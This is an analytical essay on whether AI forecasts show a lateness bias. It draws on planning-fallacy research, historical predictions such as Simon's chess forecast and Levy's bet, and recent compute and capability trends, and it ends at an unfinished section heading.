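# AI milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, and whether forecasts have a lateness bias

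## The planning fallacy, Hofstadter's law and what an early arrival can show

People have published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. Some forecasts give a date for a single skill, such as beating the world champion at chess, and others give a date for a machine that can do everything a person can. Many of the early dates passed without the predicted event. A common explanation from the psychology of planning is that people underestimate how long their work will take, and AI researchers who forecast AI are forecasting their own work. If so, AI milestones should tend to arrive later than forecast.

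Some of the best-known recent AI milestones came earlier than many people in their fields had expected. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's strongest players at the board game Go. In 2020 the company's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced the general public to fluent machine-written prose. How far these early arrivals count against the explanation depends on exactly what it claims and which forecasts it covers.

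A lateness bias is a systematic tendency for events to happen later than forecast. An event arrives early if it happens before the date by which the forecaster gave it a 50% chance of happening, and late if it happens after that date. The error is the actual date minus the forecast date, so it is positive for late arrivals and negative for early ones. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are poor substitutes for these terms, because someone who dreads a machine that can do every job would call a distant date optimistic.

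### Why people underestimate their own tasks

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy in a 1977 technical report, *Intuitive Prediction*, though later authors usually cite the 1979 paper of the same title. The fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks ran over. Their examples include scientists and writers who still miss their own schedules after years of doing so, and engineers who set dates for power station repairs. They thought wishful thinking explained part of the bias, but the bias often appears even when underestimating carries a penalty.

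Their main explanation is that planners focus on the parts of the job at hand. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each of these is likely, but all of them together may not be. With ten independent hazards, each with a 7% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.93 to the tenth power, or 48%. People don't grasp this intuitively. When they add slack, they add too little because they anchor on their original estimate.

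The best-known test is in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of their submission date, then one date if everything went as well as it possibly could and another if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates. The students took 55.5 days on average.

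| Estimate | Average, in days from the call | Students who finished by their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The best estimates therefore had an average error of about +22 days. Even the worst-case dates were a week too early on average, though with so few students that gap could be due to chance. These averages cover only the 33 students who finished. Four others had still not submitted two semesters later, and leaving them out makes the overrun look smaller than it was. Statisticians call this censoring. A forecast's error can't be measured until the event happens, and this matters much more for AI, where many of the forecast events are still to come.

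Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The forecasts therefore ranked the students roughly correctly, even though the predicted times were wrong on average.

In a further experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were possible problems and 7% concerned past experience. Reminding students of the past did not help by itself. In another experiment, the bias vanished only for students who had to say how their usual finishing times bore on the current assignment. Their average error was 0.1 days, against 1.3 days in the control group. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, but some were now too early and others too late, so the errors cancelled out in the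 average.

The most useful of these experiments for AI had people forecast when others would finish a task. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students some information about participants in the control group, including each participant's deadline and own prediction, and asked when that person would finish. Participants had predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The participants' predictions were therefore 1.3 days too early on average, and the observers' were 1.7 days too late. The task was a single computer assignment due within a week or two, so the figures can't be extrapolated to decades of research. But the result suggests that the bias comes from being the person with the plan, and many people who forecast AI have no part in building it.

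The bias has other limits too. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the hours a task takes from the date it is finished. People misjudge the date more, because interruptions, other duties and procrastination delay it without adding to the hours. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that underestimation disappears when the task is new to the person. They think people underestimate future tasks partly because they remember past ones as shorter than they were, and people have no such memories of a new task. They also found, in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008), that people tend to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and underestimate longer ones. Building a machine to do something no machine has done before is a new task, so the bias may not apply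 to it, although their experiments used tasks lasting only minutes.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he had everyone write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been in line with the rest, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later.

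The written guesses came from the inside view, or estimating from the details of the case at hand. Fox's answer to the second question came from the outside view, or estimating from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view because it ties the prediction to a plan. The story is a good illustration but weak evidence, since Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He argues for the outside view on the more general ground that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly what range to expect.

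Kahneman and Tversky's remedy combines a forecaster's hunch about a particular case with the average for similar cases. For example, a publisher might have a hunch that a book will sell 12,000 copies, when books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. If the correlation between such hunches and actual sales is about 0.6, the forecast should be 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. The weaker the correlation, the closer the forecast should be to the average.

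The outside view needs a class of similar cases, which Wiese and colleagues remark that a planner can seldom find easily. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a question with little or no record of similar cases. The date when a program would first beat a Go champion was a similar question. A forecaster taking the outside view would have moved that date later after comparing it with past AI milestones that arrived later than forecast, or earlier after comparing it with recent ones that arrived ahead of forecast.

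### Hofstadter's law

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who changed his mind about AI in 2023, joked about the same experience in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter's law is that "it always takes longer than you expect", even when you allow for the law. This isn't literally true, since three in ten of the Waterloo students met their own best estimate.

Hofstadter illustrated his law with computer chess. People had once thought a computer would be world champion within ten years, but ten years later the day still seemed more than ten years away. It came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The example does not quite fit the planning fallacy, which is about predicting one's own work, as when a student estimates when a thesis will be finished. Many people who made guesses about chess were predicting someone else's work. Hofstadter's joking law applies to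 both kinds of prediction and does not distinguish between them.

### What an early arrival contradicts

The saying that AI always takes longer than people think can be based on any of three claims, and an early arrival has different implications for each.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. There is good evidence for it, at least for longer tasks that people have planned. AlphaGo's win does not contradict it, because a test would require the dates that DeepMind's team set for itself, rather than an outside Go expert's guess.

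A much bolder claim is that people underestimate all waiting times, whoever does the work. The student observers are evidence against this, since they overestimated. If an outsider predicts that a program will need ten more years to win at Go and one wins in two, that is also evidence against it.

The remaining claim is that forecasts of AI in particular underestimate how long it will take. This could be true even if the bolder claim is false, and for reasons that have little to do with how people plan. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of large construction projects may deliberately understate the time and cost to win approval, and people raising money for AI research have a similar motive. Early arrivals in Go, protein structure and machine-written language are direct evidence on this claim.

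A single early arrival disproves the claim that AI milestones always arrive late, but they could still usually do so. Suppose that 80% of milestones arrive late. Among ten independent milestones, the chance that at least one arrives early is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the chance that three or more do is 32%. Three early arrivals out of ten would therefore be unremarkable. Three out of three would be hard to reconcile with an 80% rate of lateness, because the chance of that is only 0.8%.

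The right comparison depends on how the cases were picked, and people remember Go, proteins and ChatGPT partly because they were surprising. Milestones that came a few years late, or have not come yet, don't make headlines. The three cases are also not independent, because large neural networks made all of them possible, and a forecaster who underrated that one technique would have been wrong about all three. A fair test has to start from a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known.

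### Median forecasts, probabilities and scores

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose that in 2015 someone gives a program a 10% chance of passing a certain exam by 2018, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2045. If a program passes in 2020, it is early, with an error of −5 years from the 2025 median. But this is not very surprising, because the forecaster gave it a more than 10% chance of happening by then.

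An unbiased forecaster should see half of all events arrive before the median forecast date, so an early arrival is not in itself a mistake. A share of early arrivals well away from half, over many forecasts, would reveal a bias.

Average errors can mislead because an event can be early only by as much as the forecast wait, but late by any amount. Suppose four events each have a median forecast of ten years and arrive after 4, 8, 12 and 40 years. Two are early and two are late, yet the average error is +6 years because the last was 30 years late. Censoring can mislead in the opposite direction. An event with a median forecast of 2040 can appear in a 2026 tally of past events only if it arrived early, so such a tally will contain too many early arrivals.

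Forecasters can misjudge their ranges as well as their medians. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, rather than 2%. Someone whose ranges are that narrow will be surprised by many early events and many late ones, even if their forecasts aren't biased in either direction.

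A probability forecast fixes the date and gives a chance, for example a 20% chance that the event happens by the end of 2025. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities given and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

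The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted to grade rain forecasts in a way that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and the score does this. A person who believes the chance is p but states q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original score runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale in common use now. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale.

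Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can show whether events came earlier or later than forecast. A bad Brier score does not show the direction, because squaring an error removes its sign. In one of the Waterloo experiments, students were on average 74% sure of finishing a piece of schoolwork by the time they had named, but 37% did. Their probabilities were too high, which is another form of lateness bias. If forecasters instead give a batch of AI milestones an average chance of 30% by some date, and 60% of them happen by then, the milestones came early.

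Neither kind of forecast can be graded without resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. The forecast "Computers will write well" has none, so two honest people could disagree for years about whether it has come true.

### Schedules and capabilities

A schedule forecast is an estimate of when a particular team will finish a planned task. Examples include the thesis dates, the textbook estimates and a company's announcement that its next model will be out in June. A capability forecast is an estimate of when any system, built by anyone using any method, will first be able to do something. The guesses about chess were capability forecasts, and the leukemia question also calls for one, though for a treatment rather than a system.

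Nearly all the evidence for the planning fallacy comes from schedule forecasts, so applying it to capability forecasts is a guess. It may not apply because a plan needs every step to go right, while a capability needs only one group to succeed by any route. The two kinds of forecast can overlap, though. A programmer who builds Go programs and predicts when such programs will beat professionals is forecasting a capability, but has a planner's knowledge of the work and may have the same bias.

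This leaves four views of the errors in AI forecasts. The oldest is that events run later than forecast in AI, as they do elsewhere, and that Go, protein structure and fluent text are exceptions. A newer view is that forecasters now underestimate AI, whatever they did in the past, so milestones tend to come early. A third is that the errors are large but have no consistent direction, and people see a pattern in the cases they happen to remember. The fourth is that teams miss their own deadlines while the field as a whole reaches capabilities earlier than people forecast, and that these two errors have different causes.

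## The view that AI arrives later than forecast, with a few exceptions

People who hold this view argue that AI researchers have promised too much too soon in the past, so the dates they give today are probably too early as well. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) checked this argument against the original sources and found support for only part of it.

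### Why researchers would miss the obstacles

An AI researcher knows which methods worked last year and can see the next few steps, but estimates leave out later obstacles because nobody has met them yet. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article on the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that researchers who have made a simple system work are already on the way to a useful, intelligent one. When researchers tried the next step, they usually ran into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. A program that considers 30 moves at each turn must examine 810,000 sequences to look four turns ahead and about 656 billion to look eight ahead. A good result on a small problem is therefore weak evidence of how much computation a large one needs.

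The computer designer Danny Hillis visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, make a related distinction between grind and insight. Grind is work that can be done with enough effort and money, and people forecast it fairly well. Insight is an idea nobody has had yet. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they knew what they were looking for. Many AI forecasts assume that only grind remains without showing that no insight is missing, for example by giving the year when computers will match the brain's processing power. Experts also tend to forecast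 well only if they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out.

A lateness bias could also come from who makes forecasts and which forecasts get published. The research group AI Impacts suggests in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that forecasts of early arrival are more likely to be published. Its rough guess is that the first effect moves the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and the second moves it less than one decade. Both effects would make AI arrive later than forecast even if no individual forecaster suffered from the planning fallacy.

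### Chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known forecast of this kind in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept computers out. Deep Blue's win came about 30 years after that deadline. Simon had written the speech with Newell, and they published it in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

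Simon was forecasting his own field. He, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of theorems, and he told the audience about other people's programs that played a fair game of checkers or rudimentary chess. He also warned that successful examples were still very few. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, concludes, as holders of this view usually do, that the most expert and imaginative people may be so excited by a field's advances that they understate its difficulties.

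Simon also forecast that evening that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. None of the three has clear resolution criteria. A judge he considered competent had already told him that a computer at the University of Illinois composed aesthetically interesting music. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The chess forecast eventually came true, but it missed its ten-year deadline by a wide margin.

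Another chess forecast had much clearer terms because it led to a bet. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy then said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating a program called CHESS 4.7. The score was 4½–1½, and no program beat him in a match until 1989. If McCarthy thought an even bet was fair, his median date was 1978 at the latest, so the win came at least 11 years late.

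Levy's record is more mixed than the bet suggests. He admitted that his 1978 opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible ten years earlier. In 1973 he had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and had been tempted to speculate that no program would earn even the lesser title of International Master before 2000. The lack of progress had led him to expect too little. He later correctly predicted that a program would first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997.

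### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" (quoted in The New Republic). He added that it might take ten years.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes between the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice has turned out badly. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts radiologists' average pay that year at $571,000. Radiologists were still in demand in November 2026, as Jones (2026) notes in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. Diagnosis takes up only about a third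 of a radiologist's time, with the rest spent on work such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. Regulators and insurers have also slowed the use of automatic diagnosis.

For abdominal scans, something close to Hinton's prediction came true, but in the tenth year rather than the fifth. In 2025 most radiology programs still looked for a single condition in a single type of image. In September 2026 researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and several hospitals published a model called DAMO RADAR, which looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the model and 26 radiologists read scans of 300 patients. On average the model did better than 23 of the radiologists, and the other three, all senior, narrowly beat it. The test left out the symptoms and medical history that a radiologist would normally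 have, and it covered only one part of the body.

Hinton accepts that his forecast was too early. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a talk in which he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would extend his forecast from five years to 15 and move the date to 2031.

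Forecasts of driverless cars are more like the thesis dates in the planning experiments, because companies were forecasting their own products. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car in a commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. It missed that date, and Argo AI, the Ford-backed company developing the system, shut down in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee riding in each car.

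Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By 2025 it was selling driverless rides in several American cities. Ford's plan failed even though another company could carry passengers without a driver, at least in a limited area, before Ford's deadline.

### A collection of 95 forecasts

People who believe AI arrives later than forecast tend to remember the forecasts that failed, so a larger collection makes a fairer test. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit, had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five of them were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

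The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common forecast put AI 16 to 25 years away, a range chosen by 34% of the 62 supposed experts and 39% of the 33 supposed non-experts. The fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012 had clustered around the same range. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters they could check gave a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

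Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts forecast no differently from anyone else, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a forecast relied on expert authority, and some people appeared in both groups. They agreed with her. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by background and counted how many expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on general AI, 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Background seemed to matter, although the groups were small.

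After the correction, the predictions are still widely spread, and about twenty years is still a popular answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise remark that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked. Someone who always answers "twenty years" gives too early a date until the event is twenty years away and too late a date after that, so this habit looks like a lateness bias only part of the time.

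The 15 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. All were forecasts of much the same event, and because it had not happened by 2012, every forecast due by then had failed. The other 80 could not yet be graded. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, it will be later than some people predicted, such as those who chose 2000, but earlier than predicted by those who chose 2050.

### How much hype there was

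Muehlhauser agrees that the early researchers expected too much, and dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. But he found that people often exaggerate the hype when they describe it later. The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicts a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also contained other careless errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

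Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, by pointing out that Simon expected people to keep jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as those on rough ground or face to face with customers. This defence is weaker because people can have a comparative advantage, meaning that it is cheaper overall to give them certain jobs, even when machines are able to do every job. The caveat therefore doesn't change Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

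Other early forecasts are genuine and were also too optimistic about timing. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved back 16 years over an eight-year period.

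Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the famous ones. In 1972, Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. The median answer therefore lay between 1992 and 2022, which was still too early but much later than a forecast of three to eight years.

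After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection contains only three forecasts of it made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. Even then, senior researchers warned against overclaiming, and in 1984 they coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

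A lateness bias in the 1960s may not have lasted. Muehlhauser thinks many researchers learned from that period's failures. In 2006, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked participants when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 who answered said more than 50 years. Another 41% said never, so AI can't arrive later than they forecast.

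### Explaining the early arrivals

People who think AI usually runs late can treat Go, protein structure and fluent text as exceptions. Levy explained his error about Go this way in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. He recalled predicting that computers would reach world-champion level in "2035 or thereabouts", and said he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would take up the problem. Exceptional teams exist, but each further milestone that arrives early makes this explanation less convincing.

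Others reply that the early milestones were narrow tasks, though chess was just as narrow and came 30 years late.

The reply that best fits the psychological research is that the people who were surprised had no part in the work. In the planning experiments, student observers overestimated how long others would take, and Go professionals or biologists might do the same with AI. But the view would then apply only to forecasts by people building the systems, which makes it much less useful. Levy also fits this explanation poorly. He had spent most of his adult life working on game-playing programs, and his forecast date for Go was still about 19 years too late.

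Early arrivals on a list of milestones drawn up in advance would count against the view, especially if AI researchers had supplied the dates. They would count more strongly the more often AI is supposed to be late. The chance that at least ten of twenty independent milestones arrive early is about 0.3% if 80% of milestones arrive late, but about 24% if only 60% do.

Revisions to forecasts can provide evidence about this view before a milestone is reached. If researchers keep giving dates that are too early, they should have to keep moving them later, as Good did. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates would be evidence against the view.

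## The view that forecasters now underestimate AI

People who hold this view think AI researchers have tended to expect capabilities too late since about 2012, when large neural networks began to outdo older methods at recognising images. They think researchers before then tended to expect capabilities too early.

In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that in 2021 most people were "systematically and severely underestimating progress in language models", the programs behind ChatGPT, which learn to predict text. She cited forecasting contests, surveys of AI researchers and private conversations, in which many researchers told her that the programming and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4 had surprised them. She expected more surprises because she thought experts were still "massively underestimating future spending on training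 runs".

Others have since made similar claims. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes several successive models that beat its author's expectations.

The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI is much better for language than for AI as a whole, and most of it dates from after 2020. Cotra herself notes that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected progress in language later than it came, but progress in games and robotics earlier than it came. Ford and Tesla also missed their dates for driverless cars during the period when forecasters were supposedly expecting too little.

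### Holding the growth of inputs fixed

Suppose a task needs 1,000 times more computation than the largest AI system now uses. That is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If computation doubles every two years, the task is 20 years away, but if it doubles every six months, the task is five years away. Two forecasters can therefore agree about how hard the task is and still give dates 15 years apart.

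The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Most of the growth comes from spending on training, which has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys has risen only 1.49-fold. If a task needs about 1,000 times as much computation as today's models use, a forecaster who counts on better chips but assumes a fixed budget will expect it in 17 years, rather than the four it would take if the overall trend continued.

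Some forecasters made nearly that assumption and explained why. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Eighty of them were superforecasters, generalists selected for strong records in earlier tournaments. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar worked out what the superforecasters' median answers implied about computation. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Their answers implied that spending would then double every 8.4 years and the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take at these and other rates.

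| Growth rate | Doubling time | Wait for 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of prices and spending | 2.8 years | 27 years |
| Better chips with a fixed budget, at the rate since 2023 | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending | 1.25 years | 12 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |

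The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because their rates are averages up to 2050 and spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for that long. But their forecast for 2024 was already too low when they made it. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022. One reader of the post defended the forecasters because they had answered before ChatGPT came out. Another replied that Microsoft had already invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

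The teams' written reasons fit the proposed mechanism well. Many forecasters started from current costs and applied what one team called "a modest multiplier". Some thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models, so spending would level off. Instead, AI companies benefited from the savings and still raised their budgets.

Cotra made a related mistake in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when anyone could afford it. Her median date was 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that her estimates were close for spending and chip prices but far too low for algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was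 about 200%. She expected effective computation, which counts both more computing and better use of it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her model requires it to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. She also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She underestimated this input, but it is not yet known whether her date was too late, because human-level AI has not arrived.

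Forecasts also depend on how much computation human-level AI needs. One of Hadshar's readers argued that this matters far more than input growth, and that a different estimate of it would move Cotra's median to about 2030 with nothing else changed. Its effect depends on the growth rate, though. Overestimating the requirement tenfold makes a forecast almost seven years too late if computation doubles every two years, but less than a year and a half too late if it doubles every 5.2 months.

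### Leaving out the next method

A forecast that extrapolates from the best current method will be too late if someone invents a better one first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this objection to Cotra's report. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, the many people looking for new ones would probably find one sooner.

According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right to expect an earlier date, but the new paradigm he had in mind had not appeared by 2026. Existing methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. A smaller change came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, the best score has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Anyone who extended the older trend would have expected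 two years of the newer progress to take almost five years.

There is less written evidence that forecasters reasoned this way. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) drawn from school mathematics competitions. The paper reported that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. It did not predict when those would arrive, and the best score rose from about 7% to 50% within a year and a half.

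Forecasts about reasoning models are a more recent example. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that more than two-thirds of these models' improvement came from longer thinking time, which companies could not keep increasing at the same pace without many more chips. Analysts therefore came to expect slower progress. Their argument was sensible for this source of improvement, but it could not rule out others. By early 2026 the Redwood Research author was again reporting that models had exceeded expectations.

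### Straight lines through accelerating trends

Even a forecaster who looks at the right trend can extend it too slowly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Suppose it had been 2.5 hours six months earlier. A forecaster who adds another 2.5 hours every half-year expects ten hours after a year, while one who assumes it will keep doubling every half-year expects 20. If it doubles about every 3.5 months, as Redwood Research estimates it did in 2025, it will be more than 50 hours.

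In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher because growth might have sped up. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she then guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, but her reasoning shows how a forecaster can notice a possible acceleration and still allow too little for it.

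Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, many of whom worked in AI and expected it to advance quickly. Many of those who explained their revenue forecasts assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

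### Caution learned from failed predictions

Forecasters who know that earlier AI predictions failed may add time to their own. This is a form of the outside view, and it works if the new case resembles the old ones. Suppose the details of a project suggest it will take five years, but past projects took twice as long as people estimated. Doubling the estimate to ten years will work well if the same obstacles remain. But if the old projects ran late because computation was scarce, and computation is now growing much faster, the extra five years may be a mistake.

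Levy underestimated computer chess and blamed his error on years of slow progress, which fits this explanation. But his account is a recollection, and anyone who predicted too late a date can give a similar explanation afterwards.

The 2022 tournament is a better-documented case. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing cost of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. One team noticed that this trend implied a run costing between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million. The team concluded that costs "seem to have flattened out". Hadshar cites later analysis that put the doubling time at about six months, which means growth had slowed but was still about fourfold a year.

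The team overcorrected, but in response to a four-year-old trend rather than to Simon's chess forecast or the AI winters. Teams also had other reasons to expect low spending, such as budget cuts at Meta and Google. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about technology in general. It is plausible that memories of AI's early failures led forecasters to underestimate AI in particular, but there is little direct evidence for this.

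### The professional cost of sounding excited

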